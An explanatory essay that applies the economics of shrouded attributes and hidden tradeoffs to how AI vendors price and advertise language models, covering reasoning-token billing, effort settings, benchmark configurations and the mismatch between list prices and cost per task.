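# Hidden costs and hidden tradeoffs in how AI companies present what their products can do

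## What is a shrouded attribute, and what would one be in an AI product?

Makers of ink-jet printers advertise a low price for the machine, but its owner will spend roughly ten times that price on ink over the machine's life. In one survey, only 3 percent of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), the economists Gabaix and Laibson treated the printer as a typical case of a pattern they also saw in banks and hotels. They noted that the printing cost of a Hewlett-Packard desk-jet took more clicks to reach from the printer's home page on the company's website than any other information about it. The company could have moved that number to the front page at almost no cost.

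Gabaix and Laibson call an attribute shrouded when a firm hides it even though it could reveal it at almost no cost. More broadly, a shrouded attribute is a price or quality that matters to buyers and that the seller could make clear, but that many buyers overlook when they choose. Hiding it is profitable only if enough buyers never notice that it is missing, because a buyer who notices a missing price will probably assume the worst.

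Ink is also an add-on. Buyers pay for it on top of the advertised base price, either at the same time or later, as they do for a hotel minibar or the fee a bank takes when a balance falls too low. Gabaix and Laibson use "add-on" only for charges that a buyer can avoid with some effort, and call unavoidable ones surcharges. Myopic buyers ignore the add-on when they choose a product, while sophisticated buyers anticipate it and make the effort to avoid it, for example by printing in draft mode or bringing their own phone to the hotel. The same person can be sophisticated about printers and myopic about bank accounts. In a British survey they cite, about half the respondents had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. In their model, if enough buyers are myopic, the add-on price can stay hidden even when competition is fierce.

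The question here is whether any of this fits the way AI companies present what their products cost and what they can do.

### True claims that leave something out

The idea of a hidden tradeoff comes from a second source, criticism of green marketing. In November 2007 TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, published a list of six "sins of greenwashing", and TerraChoice's *The Seven Sins of Greenwashing* (2009) added a seventh. The first sin on the list is the "sin of the hidden trade-off", which a seller commits by calling a product green based on an unreasonably narrow set of attributes. In TerraChoice's example, paper may really come from a sustainably harvested forest, but the buyer still learns nothing about the energy, greenhouse gases and water pollution involved in making it, which may matter as much or more. Thomas Lyon, who studies sustainable business at the University of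 Michigan, says in The Conversation's *How corporations use greenwashing to convince you they are battling climate change* that the organisation mentions the good thing and leaves out the bad things that come with it.

TerraChoice listed hidden tradeoffs separately from lies ("fibbing"), claims without evidence, and claims too vague to mean anything, such as "all-natural", which can describe poisons like arsenic. A claim with a hidden tradeoff can be true, precise and well documented.

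TerraChoice's statistics are less trustworthy than its categories. For its 2009 report, it found at least one sin in over 98 percent of the 2,219 North American products it surveyed, and according to Trellis, only one of the 1,018 products in its 2007 study had none. Because nearly every product fails, the test can't distinguish bad products from ordinary ones. TerraChoice also sold advice to the marketers it was judging, and a reviewer at Trellis found that a later TerraChoice report broke the firm's own rule about proof by presenting findings without the supporting data.

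In an AI product, a hidden tradeoff is a gain on an advertised measure that comes with a loss on one the seller does not advertise. This overlaps with shrouding, but a hidden tradeoff also requires that whatever improved the advertised measure made the other one worse.

### What an AI buyer pays for, and what the scores describe

A business that builds AI into its software usually rents a language model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and pays by the token. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a long one. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, estimates in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, its profile of Anthropic's leading public model, that a million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages. Vendors quote one price for input tokens, the text that goes into the model, and a higher one for output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10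 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 and $40.

Buying tokens differs from buying paper by the sheet because current models generate a long stretch of working before the visible answer. These reasoning tokens do not appear in the reply, but the vendor usually bills them as output. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Its sample usage record shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, that call would cost about six cents, including a little over five cents for text the buyer never sees. If the model reaches the output limit while it is still reasoning, the buyer pays and gets no answer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) found even higher shares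 of hidden tokens in many cases, with more than 90 percent of the tokens on the bill never reaching the user.

Buyers can partly control this with the effort setting, which changes how much a model reasons and therefore what it costs and how long it takes. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer five levels on their top models, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort*, another guide for developers, describes the setting as a signal rather than a strict token budget. The default is "high" on Claude Opus 5 but "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5, so a customer who relies on the default gets less effort after upgrading.

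Reasoning is probably the closest equivalent to printer ink in AI products, though the fit is loose. Customers can avoid some of the charge by turning the effort down, which makes that part an add-on in Gabaix and Laibson's sense. They can't switch reasoning off entirely on Opus 5.5, so some of the charge is a surcharge. Customers also see the reasoning token count with the first answer, while a printer owner may wait months for the first cartridge to run out.

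Effort matters more when the model works as an agent, repeatedly taking an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and using the result to choose the next one. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the effort level also controls how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a job before checking in with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. The same model at two effort settings is close to being two products. A customer uses a configuration, meaning the model together with its effort setting, tools, harness, safeguards and number of attempts.

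Claims about quality mostly rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite index that averages nine benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 65, but that score is for one configuration, "Max, Default Fallback". Fallback means that when a safeguard flags a request, another, usually weaker, model handles it. In this configuration, the average task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes, while the median time for comparable models was about 13 minutes.

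Anthropic advises customers to start Fable 5.2 at "high". It recommends "max" only for testing the most the model can do, or for the occasional job where neither speed nor cost matters, because "max" often does only slightly better than the level below. So the top score in the ranking comes from a setting that the vendor recommends against for most work. Artificial Analysis' own page shows the cost and time beside the score, but the tradeoff is hidden when somebody quotes only the 65.

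Developers put much of the remaining detail in a system card or model card, a document reporting how they tested a model and what its limits are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as configurations of one model, with stricter and looser safeguards. Its summary is mostly about dangers, including help with biological weapons, hacking ability, and the risk that the model itself misbehaves. Buyers with questions about price or reliability are probably not its main audience.

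### What counts as shrouding

Buyers of AI products lack a lot of information, but only some of it is shrouded. A vendor may be withholding something, may have put it in a note, may not know it, or may be selling a product that nobody could describe simply. The buyer is equally uninformed in each case. Gabaix and Laibson distinguish shrouding from the cost of communicating, so an attribute counts as shrouded only if the seller could have made it clear at little cost.

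Withheld information, the most obvious candidate, is closer to plain secrecy than to shrouding, because a careful customer at least knows what is missing. OpenAI does not show customers the raw reasoning they pay for. On many of its models, Anthropic leaves the reasoning summary blank by default and charges the same whether or not it is shown. Both companies disclose this in their documentation, and OpenAI reports the token count after each call.

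The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a harder case. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics, and that the safeguards behind this switch triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. Yet *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, and on one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. A customer whose work resembled that benchmark would have learned very little from the average.

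Sellers also disclose some information only in notes. Below GPT-6 Astra's headline prices, OpenAI adds that it charges twice the input rate and one and a half times the output rate for the whole request if the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. A call with a 2,000-token reply therefore costs $2.80 with a prompt of 270,000 tokens and $5.75 with one of 280,000. Notes about scores can be just as easy to miss. Two days after publishing the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected it to show that the model's best result on Vending-Bench came at "high" effort, not "max". Anyone who had chosen the more expensive "max" setting to get that result would have had to read the changelog to learn of the correction.

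Gabaix and Laibson count fine print as a way of shrouding, so a seller can disclose an attribute in a note and still be shrouding it. Whether the attribute is shrouded depends on how many buyers miss the note, and there is very little evidence on how many AI buyers do. But OpenAI's note is directly under the price, which makes it much easier to find than information Hewlett-Packard put behind a chain of links.

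There are some facts about AI products that nobody has measured. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* as the first systematic study comparing list prices with the actual cost of running reasoning models. They ran each model at a single reasoning setting and left the effect of effort on cost for later work. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out this gap and takes up part of the question, for one model on 30 competition mathematics problems. Vendors can't reveal numbers they don't have, but they run the service and are better placed than anyone to measure it. A vendor that avoids a cheap test because the result might look bad is doing something very like shrouding, though outsiders would find it hard to tell that vendor from one that never thought of the test.

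The last case is complexity that no seller chose. Chen and colleagues sent the same query to the same model repeatedly and found that the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the amount of reasoning is determined inside the model on each request. A vendor therefore cannot quote the exact price of a call in advance, so the missing quote is not shrouding. But the vendor could publish an average and a spread for common kinds of task, and the unpredictability of individual calls does not excuse leaving those out. Vendors also choose to bill by the token. If they charged by the finished task, they would bear the uncertainty about cost instead of their customers.

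### Three claims that can fail separately

The suspicion that AI companies profit from hidden costs and tradeoffs combines several claims. Any of them could be true without the others, but the shrouding account is correct only if they all are.

One possibility is that vendors favour bundled or compound claims. A compound claim is a single number that depends on several things all holding, such as an agent's success rate on a task with many steps. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of language model prices, suggests that future price schedules may bundle visible output, hidden reasoning and adjustable computing power, which would make prices per million tokens hard to compare across vendors. Such bundling wouldn't show that vendors prefer it, because a model that reasons has more to charge for than one that doesn't. Better evidence of a preference would be a vendor leading with a compound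 number when it had a simple, informative one available. Direct evidence about motives is thin, and some of it points the other way, since a company intent on selling tokens would be unlikely to advise customers against using the most expensive setting.

A separate claim is that buyers misjudge what they are told. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues found that the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 55 of 252 comparisons. *The Price of Thinking* cites a later figure of about one in three of 336 comparisons. These figures are evidence of buyers' mistakes only if buyers choose by list price, and for that Chen and colleagues rely on their discussions with practitioners, which are weak evidence. A business that watches its bill for a week may correct the error by itself.

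The remaining claim is that competition does not correct the error. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports a sharp fall in the relative price per token of reasoning models, a price every buyer can see. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, the price of reasoning models fell within two quarters from 83 times that of ordinary models to about half. This does not refute the claim, because vendors can compete on a visible price while other costs stay hidden, as printer makers do when they advertise low prices for printers. A better test would be whether a vendor with a low cost per finished task can win customers by advertising it. Artificial Analysis already publishes that figure for dozens of models, so buyers could check the vendor's claim.

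## Why does competition not force sellers to reveal what buyers overlook?

A vendor whose model finishes tasks cheaply has a reason to advertise it. Once it does, customers should wonder why other vendors keep quiet. Economists formalized this reasoning around 1980 and concluded that sellers will reveal everything they know about their quality, even if no law requires it. Their argument implies that shrouded attributes should not exist.

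### The argument that sellers will reveal everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller can't get away with lying, because anyone can open the box later and count, but is free to be vague or to say nothing. The reasoning then runs from the fullest box downwards:

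- A seller with 100 apples will say so, since any vaguer statement would bring a lower price.
- Buyers know this, so they conclude that a seller who does not claim 100 has at most 99. A seller with 99 apples now gains by saying so.
- The same reasoning applies to 98 apples, then to 97, and so on down.
- In the end, buyers take silence to mean an empty box, and "at least six apples" to mean exactly six.

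Buyers' suspicion can lead a seller to disclose everything, which economists call unravelling. This doesn't depend on competition. In Grossman's model, the seller is a monopolist who will never meet these buyers again, and still discloses everything.

Grossman also considered quality that nobody can easily check, such as how well a factory has built a car. A warranty can then replace disclosure. If bad cars break down more often, buyers will treat anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. An AI vendor could do the equivalent by charging only for tasks its model completes correctly. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. The success of an AI task also depends on the customer's instructions and data, so a vendor with a good model might still refuse to offer such a guarantee.

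In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misreport them, provided the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom then looked at a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst of those reported. Suppose an AI vendor runs thirty benchmarks and puts the best eight on its launch page. That selection will not fool a customer who knows about the other twenty-two, but it may well fool one who doesn't know how many tests the vendor ran. Milgrom mentioned this last case but did not explore it.

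In practice, sellers withhold a lot of information. Restaurants, for example, rarely published their hygiene reports until regulators compelled them to. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling: quality has a single, well-defined dimension; sellers know their own quality and buyers do not; disclosure is free; competing sellers do not act strategically towards each other; buyers will pay something for any improvement; buyers all have the same tastes; buyers draw the right conclusion from silence; and everybody knows how quality is distributed in the market.

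Several of these conditions can fail without any buyer making a mistake. If disclosure costs money, only sellers above some level of quality will pay for it, and Dranove and Jin observe that highly ranked hospitals often advertise their rankings while average ones stay silent. If some AI vendors have never measured what a typical task costs on their models, a vendor that has measured it and found it unfavorable can stay silent and be taken for one of them. Dranove and Jin also note that even the makers of less harmful cigarettes were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm, because doing so would have put people off smoking altogether. A vendor whose agents fail less often than its rivals' might have a similar reason not to mention failure.

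Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when a product has several attributes and buyers have different tastes, a firm may choose not to disclose its quality, whether high or low, even if disclosure is free. Better-informed buyers can become more sensitive to price, which starts a price war that hurts both high- and low-quality firms. This explanation fits AI fairly well because language models differ in speed, accuracy and cost, and customers weigh these differently. An AI vendor's silence is therefore weak evidence of shrouding, which also requires some buyers to draw no conclusion from silence.

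### How a hidden price survives

Gabaix and Laibson model a market in which some buyers overlook add-on prices. Each firm sets a base price p and an add-on price p̂, and decides whether to advertise the add-on price, which it can do for free. A share α of buyers are myopic and compare only base prices. The rest are sophisticated and work out the add-on price even when it isn't advertised.

A buyer who is aware of the add-on can also make an effort, when choosing a firm, to avoid needing it later. That effort is equivalent to paying an amount e, which is less than p̄, the most a firm can charge for the add-on. Above p̄, buyers walk out, complain or find some last-minute way around it. If any firm advertises its add-on price, some of the myopic buyers notice and become sophisticated about every firm in the market.

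A firm can charge the maximum for the add-on and sell it only to myopic buyers, which earns it αp̄ per customer. Or it can charge e, the most that a sophisticated buyer will pay, and sell the add-on to everybody. Hiding the price is the better choice if αp̄ is greater than e, so the condition for shrouding is

α > e/p̄.

Sarver (2024), in *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture notes on the model, includes the firm's costs. If the add-on costs ĉ to supply, the threshold becomes (e − ĉ)/(p̄ − ĉ). If the base good costs c, and competition has removed all profit, the base price under shrouding is

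p = c − α(p̄ − ĉ).

The base price is below cost because firms compete away their add-on revenue by cutting the price that buyers look at.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to supply. Add-ons such as parking and internet cost the hotel nothing and sell for $20. Avoiding them takes $5 worth of effort, and half of the guests are myopic. Hotels hide the add-on price when the share of myopic guests is above 5/20, or 25 percent, so they hide it here. Add-ons bring in an average of $10 per room, and competition pushes the room price down to $90. An honest rival then opens, charging $100 with everything included.

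| Guest | Total cost at the $90 hotel | Total cost at the honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | $110 | $100 |
| Sophisticated | $95, including $5 of effort | $100 |

The myopic guest would save $10 by moving to the rival, but compares only the first hotel's $90 room price with the rival's $100 and stays. If the rival advertises to warn people about add-ons, the guests who take notice spend $5 to avoid them and stay at the first hotel for a total of $95. The campaign costs the first hotel money and helps its guests, but the rival gains nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". The rival can't fix this by changing its prices, because to attract an educated guest it would have to charge less than $95 for a room that costs $100 to provide.

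If only 10 percent of guests were myopic, however, add-ons would bring in $2 per room, the room price would be $98, and a sophisticated guest would pay $103. A rival charging $101 with everything included would win all the sophisticated guests and make $1 on each.

Sellers can more easily keep an add-on hidden when it is easy to avoid. If avoiding it took $15 of effort instead of $5, an educated guest would face a total of $105 at the first hotel and would move to the honest one. If nobody can avoid the charge, everybody pays it and competition lowers the base price by the full amount, so no group of buyers subsidises another.

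The hotels make no extra profit from hiding the price. Myopic guests pay $110 and sophisticated ones $95, so the myopic guests subsidise the sophisticated ones. The only waste is that half the guests spend $5 to avoid something that costs nothing to provide. Sarver notes that educating a few more guests increases this waste, until the share of myopic guests falls to the threshold.

With these numbers, the same market has a second stable outcome, in which every hotel advertises its add-on price, provided that the advertising reaches more than half of the myopic guests. Prices in a market may therefore stay hidden partly because no seller was the first to advertise them.

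Gabaix and Laibson extended the model to buyers who learn. Suppose each guest faces the add-on decision 12 times, and a myopic guest pays the hidden $20 only the first time. Half the guests are myopic, so the hotel collects enough to subsidize each guest by $10. An educated guest would have to make the $5 effort 12 times, for a total of $60, to get that subsidy, so the honest rival wins easily. If all buyers face the same number of decisions, the threshold share of myopic buyers is e/p̄ multiplied by that number and divided by the number of decisions a myopic buyer makes before learning. Here the threshold is 300 percent, which is impossible to meet because the share cannot exceed 100 percent.

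Gabaix and Laibson expect shrouding to persist because new customers will arrive, old ones will forget, and firms will invent new ways of hiding charges. They think a typical add-on starts out hidden and expensive, then becomes more visible and cheaper.

### Other reasons why prices stay hidden

If firms hand all of the hidden revenue back to buyers, it isn't clear why they would work hard to protect it. Glenn Ellison's *A Model of Add-on Pricing* describes a market in which firms keep some of it. The buyers are rational and know hotel minibars are expensive, but they wouldn't hear about it if one hotel cut the price of a Coke from $3 to $2. Some of them are "cheapskates", who chase low prices and buy few add-ons. A firm that cuts its base price attracts too many cheapskates, so firms cut less and profits rise.

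If buyers are similar, this effect disappears, and hidden add-ons matter no more than if every firm quoted a price exactly $17 too low. Ellison also finds that the arrangement breaks down if advertising is free, because a firm could then advertise a slightly cheaper add-on and take its rival's best customers. So if buyers are not myopic, add-on prices stay hidden only when some obstacle keeps firms from communicating them.

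Firms may create that obstacle themselves. *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009) describes firms that complicate their price structures so that fewer buyers become knowledgeable, and prices may even rise as more firms enter. Complexity can affect buyers who want to compare prices as well as those who never think to. *Add-ons as an Obfuscation Strategy on the Internet*, by Sara Fisher Ellison, reports that online retailers turned to add-ons when a price search engine made their prices easy to compare, because that competition would have driven their margins towards zero. A public ranking of AI models by token price could similarly make it more profitable to raise costs that the ranking leaves out.

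Gaudeul and Sugden (2009), in *Spurious complexity and common standards in markets for consumer goods*, modelled how competition can instead push firms towards prices that are easy to compare. Many people simplify a hard choice by considering only the offers they can easily compare. A firm with a confusing tariff loses those customers, so it has a reason to adopt the same format as other firms. The price per million tokens may be such a format, but a common format can still leave out most of what determines the bill.

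In a 2017 paper on inferior products, Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka added the assumption that the visible price can't fall below a floor. Firms then can't return all of the hidden revenue to customers through lower visible prices, so they keep the rest as profit. If the product is worth having and there are enough competitors, one of them will prefer to reveal the hidden price and take the whole market. But if customers have a better alternative, revealing the price only sends them to it, so no seller of the inferior product reveals it. Bad products can therefore be more reliably profitable than good ones. A free AI service is at such a floor, since a vendor can't easily charge a negative price.

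Buyers may also be less naive than the guests at the $90 hotel. *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (Antler and Spiegler, 2024) models buyers who know that a low headline price probably means a high hidden charge, but are not very good at working out how high. Their guesses are right on average but wrong in particular cases. Hidden charges are then, if anything, lower and headline prices higher than in a market of perfectly rational buyers. This model may describe AI customers better than one in which buyers ignore hidden charges entirely, because most developers presumably know that models produce reasoning tokens, even if they can't say how many.

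Gabaix and Laibson fixed the initial share of myopic buyers. In Balzer and Young's *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), the share of naive buyers depends on the buyers' own decisions. Buyers can become sophisticated, for example by spending time or paying for professional advice, and they do so if staying naive would leave them worse off. A seller that exploits naive buyers more deeply therefore ends up with fewer of them, so a monopolist limits how deeply it exploits them.

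Competing firms don't hold back in the same way. A firm that cut its hidden charges would have to make its offer look less attractive to break even, and would lose its naive customers to a rival. Competition can then increase exploitation, and what buyers spend on protecting themselves can leave them worse off overall. Balzer and Young model people who misjudge their own self-control, like a borrower who plans to repay early and then makes only the minimum payments. Their results apply only by analogy to an engineer choosing a language model.

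### Experiments with sales tax and shipping charges

This matters only if real buyers overlook charges, and experiments in shops suggest that they do. In a study published in 2009, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft tested price tags in a California grocery store where shelf prices left out the 7.375 percent sales tax added at the till. For three weeks, they added tags showing the price with tax for about 750 products, such as cosmetics and deodorants. Demand for these products fell by about 8 percent relative to products and stores without the new tags. Yet most shoppers they surveyed knew which goods were taxed, so shoppers seem to have had the information but not used it while choosing.

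Sellers can profit from this kind of inattention. In an early experiment on eBay, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan sold CDs and video games with either a $4 opening bid and free shipping or a one-cent opening bid and $3.99 shipping. The lowest possible total was $4 either way, but the listings that opened at one cent earned more on average.

Jennifer Brown joined them for a larger study, published in 2010, which auctioned iPods on websites in Taiwan and Ireland. They varied the shipping charge and how openly the listing showed it. A bidder paying full attention would bid a dollar less for every extra dollar of shipping, leaving the seller's revenue unchanged. But raising a hidden charge increased revenue. Unravelling can't explain that, because bidders should have assumed the worst about a charge they couldn't see. When the charge was low, however, sellers did better by showing it, as the apple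 seller would.

Buyers overlook costs in bigger purchases too. Gabaix and Laibson cite research in which buyers of refrigerators and other appliances responded far more to the purchase price than to the cost of the electricity the appliance would use. In another experiment they cite, even MBA students avoided high-fee investment funds only when the researchers pointed out the fees.

These experiments are good evidence that buyers neglect some charges and that a seller can gain from this neglect. None of them tests the curse of debiasing, which is a claim about why competitors leave each other's customers uninformed. Most of the purchases were small and one-off, while a business may send thousands of requests a day to the same AI vendor.

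### How well the AI market fits

AI buyers can see the price per token but may misjudge how many tokens a task will take. Gabaix and Laibson considered a variant in which myopic buyers underestimate how much of the add-on they will use, as people do with credit cards, and said their results would still hold.

Some features of the market do seem to favour shrouding. Customers often don't read terms. *A reexamination of the "lemons" market* points to evidence that consumers rarely read and compare warranties before they buy. A hurried customer could miss a term such as OpenAI's higher rate for very long prompts. A vendor can also charge little or nothing at first and recover the money as usage grows. That would be the AI version of the $90 room, though outsiders can't easily tell whether any vendor does this, because they would need to know its costs.

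But plain per-token billing lacks the subsidy that produces the curse of debiasing. Educated guests stay at the $90 hotel because other guests pay for part of their room. A customer who pays by the token gets no such subsidy, at least if the vendor earns a similar margin on every token.

Suppose vendor A charges $10 per million tokens and its model uses 200,000 on a typical task, while vendor B charges $15 and its model uses 100,000. The task costs $2 with A and $1.50 with B. A customer who compares list prices will choose A. If B explains the difference, that customer can save 50 cents a task by switching, unless a lower effort setting brings A's model below 150,000 tokens without spoiling the result. So B has good reason to advertise its cost per task, and the unravelling argument applies again. If hotel-style shrouding exists in AI, it is more likely in subscriptions and free services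 with paid extras than in the API.

Many AI customers are also professionals, but this protects them less than one might expect. Balzer and Young's model suggests that the size of the loss matters more than the type of buyer. Balzer and Young cite research on payday loans in which only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their future borrowing. In other research they cite, people keep paying for subscriptions they no longer value because each charge is too small to bother with. A company that spends a million dollars a month on tokens will probably find out what its tasks cost, while a team that spends $50 may never check. Even in a large company, the engineer who picks the model may not be the person who sees the bill.

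Easy switching is weaker evidence against shrouding than it seems, since the hotel guests can switch freely and the add-on price still stays hidden. The ability to leave after discovering the charge is what matters, because it limits how high the charge can go. If a guest could walk out at a cost of $8, the hotel could charge at most $8 for the add-ons instead of $20. The share of myopic guests needed to make hiding the price profitable would then rise from 25 to 62.5 percent, so hiding it would no longer be profitable if half the guests were myopic.

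An API customer can often see a token count with the first reply and send the next request to another vendor, but switching is harder for a company that has built and tested its software around one model. What customers learn from experience also goes out of date when vendors replace models or change their default settings.

Independent testing is probably the strongest reason to doubt the shrouding account. Gabaix and Laibson expected third parties to speed up disclosure, although they warned that non-profit testers may lack money and commercial ones may have reasons to give bad advice. A cheap vendor can point to Artificial Analysis' figures instead of asking customers to trust its own, at least for the costs that Artificial Analysis measures. However, a customer whose work is nothing like the tests may learn little from them.

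### What to look for

Gabaix and Laibson proposed several ways for a regulator or researcher to detect shrouding. The following tests apply those methods, and the authors' prediction about advertising, to AI.

| Evidence | Expected if vendors shroud costs | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' estimates of what a task will cost | Most estimates are too low | Errors go both ways and roughly cancel out |
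| Reactions to changes in cost | A higher list price drives away more customers than an equal rise in cost from extra tokens | Customers react equally to both |
| Vendors' websites | Cost per task is harder to find than less important facts, although the vendor knows it | Vendors show it beside the list price |
| Margins | Entry products sell at or below cost, and extra usage earns high margins | Margins are similar throughout |
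| Experience | New customers overspend, then learn to avoid the cost | Experience makes no difference |
| Advertising | Vendors with a low cost per task don't advertise it, or gain little when they do | They advertise it, win customers, and rivals follow |

Most of these tests are inconclusive on their own. Customers might underestimate a cost because it is hard to predict, even if no one is hiding it. Gabaix and Laibson treat cheap base products with expensive add-ons as necessary for a shrouded market but not as proof of one, and Ellison's model produces much the same prices with rational buyers. The advertising test is more informative, because the curse of debiasing predicts that educating a rival's customers won't be profitable. If a vendor repeatedly won business by publishing an accurate cost per task, the hotel model would describe that part of the market poorly, no matter how many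 of its customers had started out myopic.

If more companies are monitoring their token bills, this could mean either that competition and experience are solving the problem or that the bills have become harder to control. The second is possible because, in Balzer and Young's model, buyers also learn more when firms exploit them more deeply. To distinguish between the two, a researcher would need to know what customers who don't monitor their bills are paying, and whether that amount is rising.

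## How well does the list price predict what a task will cost?

Claude Fable 5.2 is 20 percent cheaper than GPT-6 Astra per token, for both input and output. But at maximum effort, an average task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost $26.54 with Fable 5.2, more than four times the $6.24 that Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports for Astra. Buyers couldn't have worked out this difference from the price list. Fable 5.2 also scored higher, 65 against 57, and some buyers will think that is worth the extra money.

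### What goes into the bill

Written out in full, the cost of a task is

cost = Σ [ U·a + K·b + (R + V)·c ] + F

The sum covers every call, including those in failed attempts that the customer repeats. U is the number of ordinary input tokens, K the cached input tokens, R the reasoning tokens and V the visible output tokens. Cached tokens are input that the vendor has recently processed and stored, so reusing them costs less. The rates are a for ordinary input, b for cached input and c for output, and F is the total of any tool fees, such as a charge for each web search. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to single calls to check the bills of companies that resell access to models.

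| Part of the bill | Can the buyer know it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Rates and tool fees | Yes, from the price pages |
| Length of the first prompt | Yes, by counting |
| Input on later turns | No, it depends on what the tools return and what the model writes |
| Share of input that is cached | Partly, it depends on the harness |
| Reasoning tokens | No |
| Visible output | Roughly, if the buyer asks for a fixed length |
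| Number of turns and retries | No, though the buyer can set a limit |

The number of turns matters a lot because the harness typically sends the whole history back to the model each time. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. On every turn it writes 1,000 tokens and a tool returns another 2,000, all of which become input for the next turn. At GPT-6 Astra's rates, the bill would be:

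| | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 335,000 | 970,000 |
| Output tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost without caching | $3.85 | $10.70 |
| Cost if the harness caches everything it can | $1.38 | $2.86 |

Doubling the number of turns nearly triples the cost without caching and slightly more than doubles it with caching. A buyer who looks up every rate in this example can still misjudge the cost by a factor of seven, because it depends on how long the agent works and how well the harness is written.

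### What the price pages show

The rates themselves are public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's product page, and OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra give these prices per million tokens, with input before output where there are two:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $8 / $40 | $10 / $50 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $1 |
| Storing input in the cache | Not on the product page | $12.50 |
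| Fast mode | $16 / $80 | $20 / $100 |
| Prompts above 272,000 tokens | Not on the product page | $20 / $75 |
| Batch jobs, which can wait | Not on the product page | $5 / $25 |
| Processing only in the US | $8.80 / $44 | Not on the model's page |

Anthropic refers readers to a separate pricing page for more detail. OpenAI's fast mode doubles whatever other rate applies, so a million input tokens can cost from $5 in a batch job to $40 in a very long prompt in fast mode. That range is wide for a model with one headline price, but customers mostly choose where they fall in it, for example by using fast mode.

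The cached rate is easier to overlook. Fable 5.2's headline input price is 20 percent below Astra's, but its cached price is 80 percent below, and an agent's input can be mostly cached. Artificial Analysis tries to account for this with a blended price that assumes 70 percent cached input, 20 percent new input and 10 percent output. These weights give $7.70 per million tokens for Astra and $5.74 for Fable 5.2. The blended price makes Fable 5.2 look even cheaper than the headline input price does, so the fourfold difference in cost per task must come mainly from how many tokens the models use.

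### How often the cheaper model costs more

In the May 2026 revision of their study, Chen and colleagues compared eight reasoning models in pairs on 12 tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions, programming and work as an agent. They found such reversals in 32 percent of comparisons, the figure given earlier as about one in three. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80 percent lower than GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38 percent higher.

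List price is a poor guide to cost, but it is better than chance. If it carried no information, the model with the lower list price would cost more about half the time. Chen and colleagues define list price as the input price plus the output price, which they say is how practitioners compare models. A buyer who weighted the two prices by expected use might predict cost somewhat better.

In the first version of the study, the largest reversal, a factor of 28, came from comparing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a broad test of knowledge. That figure is less informative because Haiku was running without extended reasoning, so the comparison was partly between a model that reasoned and one that didn't. Reversals between reasoning models were also large. Claude Opus 4.6 answered a set of short factual questions for $41.20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, at less than half the list price, cost $366.70.

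Most of these reversals came from reasoning tokens. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved a probability problem about a lottery, with visible answers of nearly the same length. GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749, which made Gemini's answer about two and a half times as expensive despite its much lower rates. When Chen and colleagues recalculated every bill with reasoning tokens free, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs. The recalculation changed only the bills, and models that actually reasoned less would probably also have got more answers wrong. In the revised study, which includes agents, reversals also occurred because some models took ten times as many turns as others on the same request.

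Which model costs more also depends on the task. GPT-5.2 cost $68.70 on the factual questions, more than Claude Opus 4.6, but on competition mathematics it cost $6.19 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $9.45. In the first version, about 11 percent of comparisons on open-ended chat were reversals, compared with 32 percent on the knowledge test. A company could measure costs carefully on one kind of task and still choose the wrong model for another.

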